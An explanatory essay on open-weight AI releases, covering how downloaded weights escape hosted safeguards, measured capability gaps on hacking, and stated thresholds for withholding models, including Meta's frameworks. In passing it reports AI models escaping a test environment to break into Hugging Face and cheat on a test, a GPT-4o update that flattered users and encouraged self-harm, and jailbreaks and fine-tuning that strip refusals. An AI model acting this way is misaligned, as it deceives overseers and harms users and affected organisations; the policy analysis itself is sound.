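# Open-weights positions that accept a capability threshold for withholding a model

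## What open weights are and why releasing them cannot be undone

Open weights are trained model parameters that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many people who favour publishing weights do so on principle, because they think a handful of companies should not control a technology this important. Some of them also say they would withhold certain models, such as one that could seriously help somebody build a weapon. The value of that statement to other developers depends partly on what a release involves, and above all on the fact that nobody can undo a release.

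A model's weights are numbers set by training. A simple spam filter might have a few thousand, one for each word in its vocabulary, and the number for "lottery" determines how strongly that word counts towards marking an email as junk. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and they no longer correspond to single words, but it is still true that anyone with the file of weights and the means to run it has the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore counts a model as open-weight only if the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A doctor's practice that downloads such a model can use it to summarise letters on its own computer, without an internet connection.

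Most people instead use AI through a hosted service. When someone types a question into ChatGPT in a browser, the text goes to the company's machines and an answer comes back, while the weights stay on those machines. The service usually includes more than a model. The same paper defines a closed model as a whole system, in which a hidden procedure may process the question, pass it through one or more models, and then process the answer. Much of the safety machinery is part of that hidden procedure.

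The term "open source" comes from software and is older and stricter than "open weights". Anyone may read the code of the Firefox browser, change it and pass on the result, for any purpose. Open-weight models often fall short of this because the developer withholds the training data or the licence restricts some uses. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, falls only slightly short. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post on the licence, one clause requires very large firms to get Z.ai's approval for a certain use. That clause puts the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, though for nearly everyone else the licence is among the most permissive. The difference hardly matters for questions of misuse, since a licence will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

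### Five properties that cut both ways

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what sets these models apart. The position paper, whose 25 authors work at universities, companies and civil-society groups, lists five properties: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. The list is useful because each property produces both benefits and risks by the same mechanism.

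Published weights quickly reach researchers, small firms and countries that no company would have picked as partners. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish them, and notes that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Published weights also reach people whom companies would have had good reason to turn away. Kapoor and colleagues point out that cost and lack of expertise still keep some of these people out, but the developer has no say in which ones.

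Customization means that users can train the model further, on their own data and for their own purposes. Firms adapt models to their own records, and researchers have improved them for languages that the original developer neglected. A company that hosts a model decides alone what the model will and won't do, whereas open weights let others decide differently. Respectable users might want that freedom. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its own systems that involved OpenAI's models in 2026, the American frontier models it turned to refused to help, so it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead. But users can also override restrictions that are sensible. Kapoor and colleagues judged the harm already considerable in one area, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users had adapted open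 image models to depict particular individuals, and once somebody shares an adapted model, people with no skill can use it.

Local use has perhaps the plainest benefit, since it lets a hospital run a model on patient records without sending them to anyone. It also means the developer cannot see what happens on the hospital's computers, or on a criminal's. This is the fifth property, weak monitoring. Many users rent space on platforms that specialise in running open models. Those platforms know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover private machines.

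Irreversibility also helps users. Companies that host models regularly retire old ones, and a scientist whose experiment used a retired model can no longer repeat it. A downloaded model stays as it was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts this among the real benefits of open weights, because users can depend on a model that no provider, including its developer, can alter or withdraw.

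After releasing a model's weights, a developer can ask the big distribution sites to stop offering the file, but it cannot reach the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on directly to one another. Meta faced this problem early. In February 2023 it released its first LLaMA model with restrictions on who could use it, and by March the weights were circulating outside those restrictions. Meta at first fought to have the copies taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In July it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

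Kapoor and colleagues describe limits to the benefits of open weights. Weights without the training data support only some kinds of research. Developers of open models mostly don't see how people use them, so they miss the feedback that helps improve hosted models. More competition among applications does little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

### Why a hosted service's safeguards stay behind

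A company that hosts a model can filter what goes in and what comes out, watch for suspicious patterns of use, check who its customers are and ban some of them. If something gets past these measures, it can patch the system or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that these measures don't carry over to open weights because the company applies them on machines it controls, and downloaded weights run on somebody else's. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, which is worth doing for honest users, but each user decides whether to run it.

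Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is stored in the weights, so it comes with the downloaded model, but the new owner can change the weights and remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently determined user can undo the safeguards of any model, so defenders can only aim to make this take more resources. Axios reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

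Hosted models can also be talked out of their refusals, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is secure without checking how good its defences are. The lasting difference is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model after it fails. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

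*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts, and that the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Readers may want to discount this contrast because the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the same asymmetry would hold even if the results had been reversed, because Anthropic could have changed its service within days, while Z.ai could have done nothing about the copies already out.

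Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in issue 465 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that most thinking about AI safety assumes a small number of companies whose platforms offer a place to intervene. If a highly capable model is released openly, he argues, the last chance to intervene is the decision to publish it.

### Terms for deciding when to withhold a model

Because releasing weights cannot be undone, people who favour open weights but would make exceptions need to say where the exceptions begin. They often use four terms to do this.

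Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to cause a particular harm, so measuring it requires a comparison with working without the model. Two studies from early 2024, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, compared language models with ordinary internet access and found no significant gain in access to the information needed for a biological attack.

A stopping point is the stated condition under which an advocate or developer of open weights would withhold a model. For example, a laboratory might publish weights by default but announce that it would withhold any model able to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon.

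A fixed threshold is a stopping point set by what the model can do, regardless of what others have released. The chemical-weapon rule is a fixed threshold if the laboratory would follow it even after a rival released an equally capable model.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the baseline, which is what existing models and other tools already make possible. A laboratory that judges releases by marginal risk might well publish a chemistry-capable model after a rival has released one, reasoning that a second such model adds little risk.

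So the two kinds of stopping point can lead to opposite decisions about releasing the same model, and a developer's decision may depend on who published first. The size of the gap between the most capable open and closed models therefore matters.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most careful public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK AISI's first public analysis of the question. It matches each open model tested with the closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. By that count, the leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

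The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, with difficulty ranging from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on these tasks. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats the 7-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks, and because a model can stall in a simulation through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also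 cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Other measurements give similar but not identical results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general abilities since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model on hacking. In late July, CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint test by the two governments' institutes, in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

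A later figure from Epoch AI is larger than AISI's, but it is counted from a different date and doesn't show the gap widening again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for its GPT-5.5 from April and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April. Epoch counts the six to seven months back from October, when it published, whereas AISI counts from the open model's release. Counted from GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August, the gap is about four or five months, the same as AISI's estimate. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of a month means little.

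The capabilities that open models gain while catching up with closed ones have changed more than the number of months they take. In July, AISI cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. By autumn, GLM-5.3 had made most of it. Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to give it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues described an openly downloadable model that could also build complete attacks on its own. Closed models have advanced in the meantime. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every run they completed,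 with their safeguards switched off for the test.

If the lag holds, developers of closed models will usually encounter a dangerous ability first, and developers of open models will have to decide some months later whether to release a model that has it. Those months help defenders, and they could also be used to reach an understanding if the open developers' intentions are clear enough to plan around. If a developer publishes on principle but names a point at which it would stop, can others base an agreement on that?

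## Unconditional and conditional arguments for open weights

Much of the public writing in favour of open weights doesn't state a point at which developers should stop publishing them, so other developers have no stopping point to plan around. Most of these texts oppose laws against open weights, which is a weaker position than unconditional advocacy, the view that developers should publish weights whatever the model can do. A developer can oppose such laws and still hold a particular model back, and several of the writers have named limits elsewhere.

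### The case for publishing whatever the model can do

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, comes closest to the unconditional position. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replies to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to give people a restricted service instead of the model itself, but the company that made the model can still retrain it, study it and use it without the restrictions.

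If AI turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology, it hardly matters who has full access to it. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, Howard thinks the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state, and that differences in power on that scale have historically led to violence and subjugation. His argument therefore gets stronger as models become more capable, and it sets no capability level above which a model should be withheld. The concern about power is common among people who wouldn't go as far as he does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

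Howard also thinks that determined attackers will get the capability anyway. They can obtain the weights file through theft, bribery or blackmail. They can also train their own model, which he estimated in 2023 would cost around $100 million, an amount most governments and any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. EleutherAI, a research collective that began as volunteers trying to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and publish the result, had made a similar argument in an early blog post. It wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed that a simple method worked. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from those actors.

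Another argument is that open weights help defenders. Howard asks whether people would feel safer if the world's best security and bioweapons researchers could all work with the full power of AI, or if only a handful of people at one company could. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, argues more specifically that volunteers who maintain open-source software without access to the closed companies' security programmes find fewer bugs than they could, while attackers can get into those programmes or train open models to find bugs.

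Restricting open weights can also cause harm. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted chatbot, her plans sit on a company's servers, where a government can request them or a spy can steal them. Many people under authoritarian rule can't pay for such a service because they have no card from a bank that the company trusts. According to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says restriction also hurts laboratories adapting models for rare diseases, start-ups serving neglected languages, and safety researchers who need the weights to audit a model. He compares weights to steel, which governments leave alone while they crash-test the cars made from it.

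### When hosted models refused to help

The best evidence for the argument about defenders comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by using leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the exposed credentials in the log never left the company.

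The Next Web reports that the attackers turned out to be two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on the test. The incident is a very useful example for supporters of open weights.

Hugging Face drew the modest lesson from it that organisations should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue went further and told CBS that the work couldn't have been done through a hosted service because of the guardrails. That was true on the day, but a provider could recognise an established company as a defender and relax its filters, much as Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Such arrangements take time, though, and small organisations would probably wait longest.

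The incident is good evidence that network defenders should have a capable open model, but weaker evidence that they need the most capable model anyone can train. GLM-5.2 was less capable than Mythos Preview at hacking, so a developer who had decided to withhold any model at Mythos Preview's level could still have published GLM-5.2.

The incident also leaves the question of biology open. At Hugging Face, attack and defence required much the same skill, understanding code that breaks into computers, and the defenders could close the hole and replace the stolen credentials almost at once. A model that helps someone design a pathogen might help someone else design a vaccine, but the disease would spread while people tested the vaccine, manufactured it and gave it to millions of people.

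### Which arguments survive a model that helps build weapons

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone with ordinary laboratory training get most of the way to building a biological weapon. The arguments made by Howard and his allies differ in whether they would still support releasing the weights.

The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway holds for states but is much weaker for lone attackers. Hugging Face (2024), answering questions from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argued that states don't need open-weight models because they would probably rather build their own. A lone attacker can't spend $100 million or bribe an engineer. Without published weights, they have to manage alone or use a hosted service whose operator might notice. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous people are also the hardest to keep out. That is reasonable when an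 attack takes money and organisation, but wrong when the model supplies the one thing the attacker lacked.

Sanfilippo replies that closed models leak. A model is a few terabytes of data, and a single employee with access and bad intentions could leak it. He considers leaks the real risk, since developers publish open models only after testing and after similar models have been available for a while. The risk of leaks is a good reason to guard closed weights better, but it does little to justify publishing the dangerous model, because a leak might never happen and publication makes the spread certain.

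Howard argues that AI could also help defend against biological threats by identifying equipment that people need to secure, such as a benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen. He admits that securing every such device would be a big job, though smaller than policing the world's computers. But the job would have to be finished before the weights were released, and biosecurity researchers could plan it with supervised access to the model.

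Restriction still does harm, but how much depends on what a stopping point takes away. Gladstein's dissident needs a private assistant that can organise a protest, and she has no use for virology. antirez points out that developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still produce a useful model. She would then get her assistant. If that approach fails, everyone loses a whole model because a small part of it is dangerous, and the restriction does much more harm.

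Howard's concern about power is the hardest to dismiss, because withholding a model leaves it in the hands of the company that made it. If every model above some level stays closed, the gap he fears grows with each generation. But publishing the model in this example would be a poor remedy. Being able to make a plague doesn't protect people from others who can, in the way that being able to read the law helps protect them from being cheated. Someone who takes the concern seriously might instead accept a threshold for withholding models if outsiders get some say over the companies that keep them. Sanfilippo wants something of this kind, a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world, because he thinks no single company should judge whether its own model is safe enough.

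Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, makes a case for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact once one begins, so they would step in after hackers with open models had done billions of dollars of damage. He thinks bioterrorism would go similarly. Most past attempts killed nobody, and AI will double an attacker's effectiveness before it multiplies it by a thousand, so a small attack should come first as a warning. His main worry is that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes before a much deadlier one. Even if one does, a government that acts after it can ban new releases but can't recall the model that the attacker used.

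### What the signatories of the July letter agreed to

The largest public statement in favour of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 companies and organisations among the signatories and noted that OpenAI signed late. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban.

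Most of the letter is about economics: wider access, more competition, and customers who don't depend on a single supplier. In a short passage on danger, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They reject prohibition in the next sentence. They don't discuss any option between prohibiting open weights and publishing every model, such as withholding one model or delaying it for six months. The reason they give, that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers', concerns only cybersecurity, and they don't mention biological or chemical weapons.

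The signatories leave room for a limit in two phrases. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which suggests that a later restriction might be timely, and they favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Neither phrase is precise enough to show which model a signatory would withhold. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also an awkward rule for open weights, because the harm would come from a model that has already been released and cannot be recalled.

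A signature therefore shows little more than opposition to a ban. Google and OpenAI signed, and both keep their most capable models closed. EleutherAI signed too, although its early post said its members would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model" because no one could know what it might do. Mozilla's older *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* was more explicit about such differences. Its signatories, including EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, stated that they held different views on how to manage and release open-source AI.

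### Lambert's case against alarm

Interconnects AI, which belongs to Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, also signed. Three months earlier, he had published one of the more careful defences of open models, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, and some commentators argued that the world's software would not be ready by the time an open model could match it.

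Lambert begins by noting that people called open models extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4, and that the fear passed both times. He grants that the danger from GPT-4 was largely hypothetical, whereas everyone can see that computer systems are open to attack. But he thinks critics were turning a specific worry about hacking into a case against open models in general, while assuming that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same.

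Lambert calls the gap between closed and open models a blessing because it gives society time to watch the frontier while still having useful open models. He estimates that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed lab's new ability. He expected the best open models to fall further behind overall, but was less sure about coding, where developers can learn a lot from public data. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking supports his doubt. It puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, which overlaps only with the bottom of his range.

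Lambert also stresses that to use a model's capabilities, an attacker needs the weights, software that lets the model use tools, and enough computing power to run it. He guesses that the leading closed models have 3 to 5 trillion parameters and that Mythos might be about twice as large. He estimates that serving an 8-trillion-parameter model would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. If these rough, illustrative estimates are close, far more people could download such a model than could run it, and publishing it would strengthen the best attackers without, in his words, "handing a nuke to every teenager".

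But $10,000 a day is the cost of running the whole model alone. Customers of a commercial host share the machines, which is why the AI Security Institute could price a full-length simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 at $46. The cost of running the model alone pushes poorer attackers towards hosts, who could watch for abuse, but it wouldn't stop an organised criminal group that expected to earn more than it spent.

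Lambert acknowledges a possible exception. Hacking may be a red line, and releasing text models above some level of capability may be "morally grey". Many people wrongly expected disinformation to create such a line much earlier. He thinks image models have already crossed one, since anyone can use open models to make sexual deepfakes of real people. He is unsure how bad the hacking problem is, and how much of the most important software people could repair during months of private access to Mythos.

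He therefore asks for narrow measures. He wants researchers to compare the hacking ability of open and closed models, to see whether open ones keep up, and he wants an independent assessment of how Mythos and Anthropic's programme for sharing it with defenders affect security. If open models are keeping up and the defensive benefit is weak, he would look for better ways to monitor that particular capability and, if necessary, try to regulate it. He argues that a general ban would only move the centre of the technology to another country. It has largely moved already. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese.

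### Three questions for classifying a position

Lambert's essay includes a possible limit, but nobody could say today which model would reach it. A contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a LessWrong forum discussion, wanted anyone publishing weights near the frontier to state clearly that they will stop at some point and to give clear criteria for when. Three questions show how close a position comes to that standard: whether it names a condition for withholding a model, whether anyone could observe if a model meets the condition, and who decides that it does.

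Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, firmly supports open weights. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had met this standard, but he thought one would.

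Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, is at the other end. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he told TIME in 2024. In a statement that Willison (2023) quotes, he compares models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. He adds that nothing in the models' behaviour justifies different rules. He was judging the models of 2023, so the statement leaves open whether he would release a more dangerous one.

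| Holder | Condition for withholding | Can anyone observe it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | None; the case for openness grows with capability | Nothing to observe | Nobody; law should govern uses |
| Mensch, for Mistral (TIME, Willison) | None based on danger | Nothing to observe | Mistral |
| EleutherAI | Unprecedented size, for example a quadrillion parameters | Yes | EleutherAI |
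| Hugging Face | A model designed specifically for harm; no capability threshold | Partly, from its training data and documentation | Hugging Face, for its own site |
| Lambert (Interconnects) | Possibly, some level of hacking ability | Not until someone sets the level | Not stated |
| Buytaert (dri.es) | Catastrophic harm becomes much easier, and blocking would help | Only with evidence about alternatives and effects | A government |
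| Sanfilippo (antirez) | Dangerous ability in fields like biology, which developers should leave out of training | Not until someone sets the level | A joint international body |

EleutherAI's example condition, a quadrillion parameters, is the easiest to observe but nearly useless. That number is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3 and over 300 times that of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Models learned to break into company networks at a tiny fraction of that size, so a rule based on it would not have stopped the release of any of them. Buytaert's condition rightly concerns the harm itself, but applying it means predicting what attackers would do with and without the model, and honest people could disagree about both predictions.

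Positions that support conditional openness can differ on who has the burden of proof. Buytaert would publish a model unless the evidence of danger is clear, while a proposal in *Beyond the Binary* would require the developer to demonstrate safety before a wider release. These positions would lead to opposite decisions about any model whose test results are ambiguous.

Hugging Face's condition differs in that it concerns a model's purpose. The company treats a model built for harassment much as it would treat malware, and it has limited the use of a model whose training made it produce abusive text. A general-purpose model that was excellent at designing pathogens would not obviously fall under that rule.

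### Principles with limits, and openness for profit

A person can sincerely support open weights and still accept exceptions. A newspaper editor can believe in publishing what governments want hidden and still leave out the name of an informant whom someone might kill. She publishes to protect people from the abuse of power, and she leaves out the name for the same reason. Many supporters of open weights don't want a few people to have power over everybody else. A model that lets one person kill thousands gives that person this kind of power, so their reason for openness is also a reason to withhold the model.

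Companies may withhold models for commercial reasons rather than because the models are dangerous. Fortune (2025) reports that Mistral professes full commitment to open source while earning money from premium models that it keeps proprietary. Mistral holds those models back because customers will pay for them, which is legitimate, but a limit based on profit could keep a harmless model proprietary and allow the release of a dangerous one. Profit can also favour openness. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

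A limit based on danger and one based on profit can look identical from outside, because a company's most dangerous model is often also its most valuable. They lead to different decisions when circumstances change. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous should keep withholding it after the price of such models collapses, and should publish a safe model even when it could have sold it. A developer that publishes only while doing so is profitable might withhold its next harmless model because investors want revenue, or release a dangerous one to win customers from a rival. Another company could plan around the first developer's limit if it knew where the limit was, but it would have to guess at the second developer's finances.

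## Fixed thresholds: withholding models that give serious help with weapons

In principle, a fixed threshold removes that guesswork, because neither the developer's finances nor its rivals' releases should change the decision. The main difficulty is defining "serious help" in a way that people can test.

Meta's framework is especially useful to study because it covers both open and closed releases. Meta (2025) set out the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, while it was still publishing the weights of its Llama models. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026.

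### From a disaster to a rule

Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent, because they mostly stay the same while the abilities of models change quickly. One of them is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta then writes a threat scenario, which describes what those people would have to do. In this case, a small group would have to learn enough science to carry out complex laboratory procedures.

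Meta works out from the scenario which abilities a model would need to help. Its examples include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical papers for non-experts. It keeps the detailed steps of each scenario private for security reasons.

Meta said in 2025 that it would not release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario.

Meta begins with sensitive tests that can rule out danger. If a model does badly on the enabling abilities, it can't enable anyone to carry out the scenario, and testing can stop. If it does well, Meta moves on to slower tests. It may have experts try to misuse the model, or it may run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it.

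Meta lists a disaster only if someone can trace a plausible path to it, the harm would be devastating, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The disaster must also be "net new", which in 2025 meant that attackers could not already cause it with existing tools. Such a threshold is therefore not completely fixed, because "existing tools" could include another company's model.

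### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

The 2025 framework assigned the highest level of risk to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In version 2, the main question is whether a model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A getaway driver contributes substantially to a bank robbery, but doesn't uniquely enable it if the robbers could easily have hired someone else.

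| Level | Reached in 2025 if the model | Consequence in 2025 | Reached in version 2 if | Consequence in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop and deploy only with sufficient mitigations |
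| High | gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate (version 2: moderate or lower) | gives no significant uplift | Release | the model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

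Version 2 treats development separately because development can contribute to an attack before any release, for example if someone steals the weights.

Suppose Meta trains a model that helps people with biology degrees produce a known pathogen. Without AI, one group in fifty would succeed, and with the model one in ten would. A rival already offers a model that helps about as much.

Under the 2025 wording, the model is not critical, because the group could have used the rival's model. Whether it is high depends on how much help the comparison group in an uplift study gets without Meta's model. Meta's definition gives that group textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the rival's model helps the comparison group, Meta's model adds almost nothing and counts as moderate, so Meta may publish the weights. If the rival's safeguards prevent that help, the uplift is large and Meta may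 not release the model.

Under version 2, the model is a material factor whether or not the rival exists, so it should count as high. Meta could still offer it as a hosted service with effective filters. Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because Meta says it will assume that attackers can train an openly released model further, which would let them remove its refusals. So the same threshold can allow a hosted release but rule out an open one.

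Meta also changed the baseline for the "net new" condition to what attackers could do without general-purpose AI, so a disaster now stays on the list even if a rival's model already makes it possible. But Meta kept existing AI models in its definition of an uplift study, so someone at the company who wanted to release the model could still argue that it adds little to what those models offer.

Now suppose the model is the first anywhere to make the attack possible, and Meta cannot find a way to reduce the risk. Under the 2025 framework, the model would have been critical and Meta would have stopped developing it. Under version 2 the model is still critical, but Meta may keep developing it if it judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels". So version 2 covers more models but is less strict about the most dangerous ones. The rules for releases changed less than the labels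 did, because the 2025 framework also provided for reducing a high-risk model to moderate.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, convenes a panel of outside experts to grade companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta among four developers that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The reviewers criticized this as a "moving goalpost".

### How much the wording can stretch

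A promise to withhold models that make a "material" difference gives the company wide discretion over what counts as material. Meta acknowledged this in a 2025 footnote, explaining that testing methods were not yet advanced enough to set definitive numbers for uplift. Senior staff made the final judgement. Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, both Meta employees, decides whether to deploy a model.

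The 2025 framework also lets Meta reclassify a model that reaches the critical level. Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the attacker and the disaster. If it found one, it could add a new scenario to the framework and move the model down to high. This is sensible if the barrier is real, since instructions for making a weapon are little use to someone who can't get the materials, but Meta would be changing the threshold after its own model had crossed it.

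Version 2 is more precise about hacking. Meta first gives the model simple challenges, such as breaking into one weakly defended machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, given ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. A model that does better is provisionally high-risk until Meta has tried it on harder tasks. Breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the rating. An outsider with the model could run much the same test to check whether Meta had judged fairly.

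For biology, the clearest number is for safeguards rather than uplift. Meta gives an example of a model above the moderate level that it would consider deploying externally. The model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to trick it. It could therefore give unsafe answers to one question in five, or three in five under such attempts, and still meet these figures. That seems lenient for a model that Meta already thinks could help with weapons, although Meta may demand more when the risk is greater. In any case, a refusal rate shows little about the safety of a model with open weights.

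The vague wording can be defended because nobody can list in advance every way a model might help with a weapon, and broad wording covers dangers that a particular test misses. A company that promises only to pass that test may also train its models to do well on it. Meta has promised to publish a report with each frontier release, giving its results and reasons, which would let outsiders dispute a judgement even if they couldn't have predicted it. Its handling of Muse Spark in 2026 is one case they can examine.

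### The promises made in Seoul

Meta's framework began as a promise made in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Meta, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and contain no exemption for open weights.

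They have a gap that matters for open developers, because they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The leading open models trail by some months, so their developers could say that the promise doesn't cover these models, even when the most advanced model of six months ago was already dangerous. Meta narrowed this gap in version 2, which also covers any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

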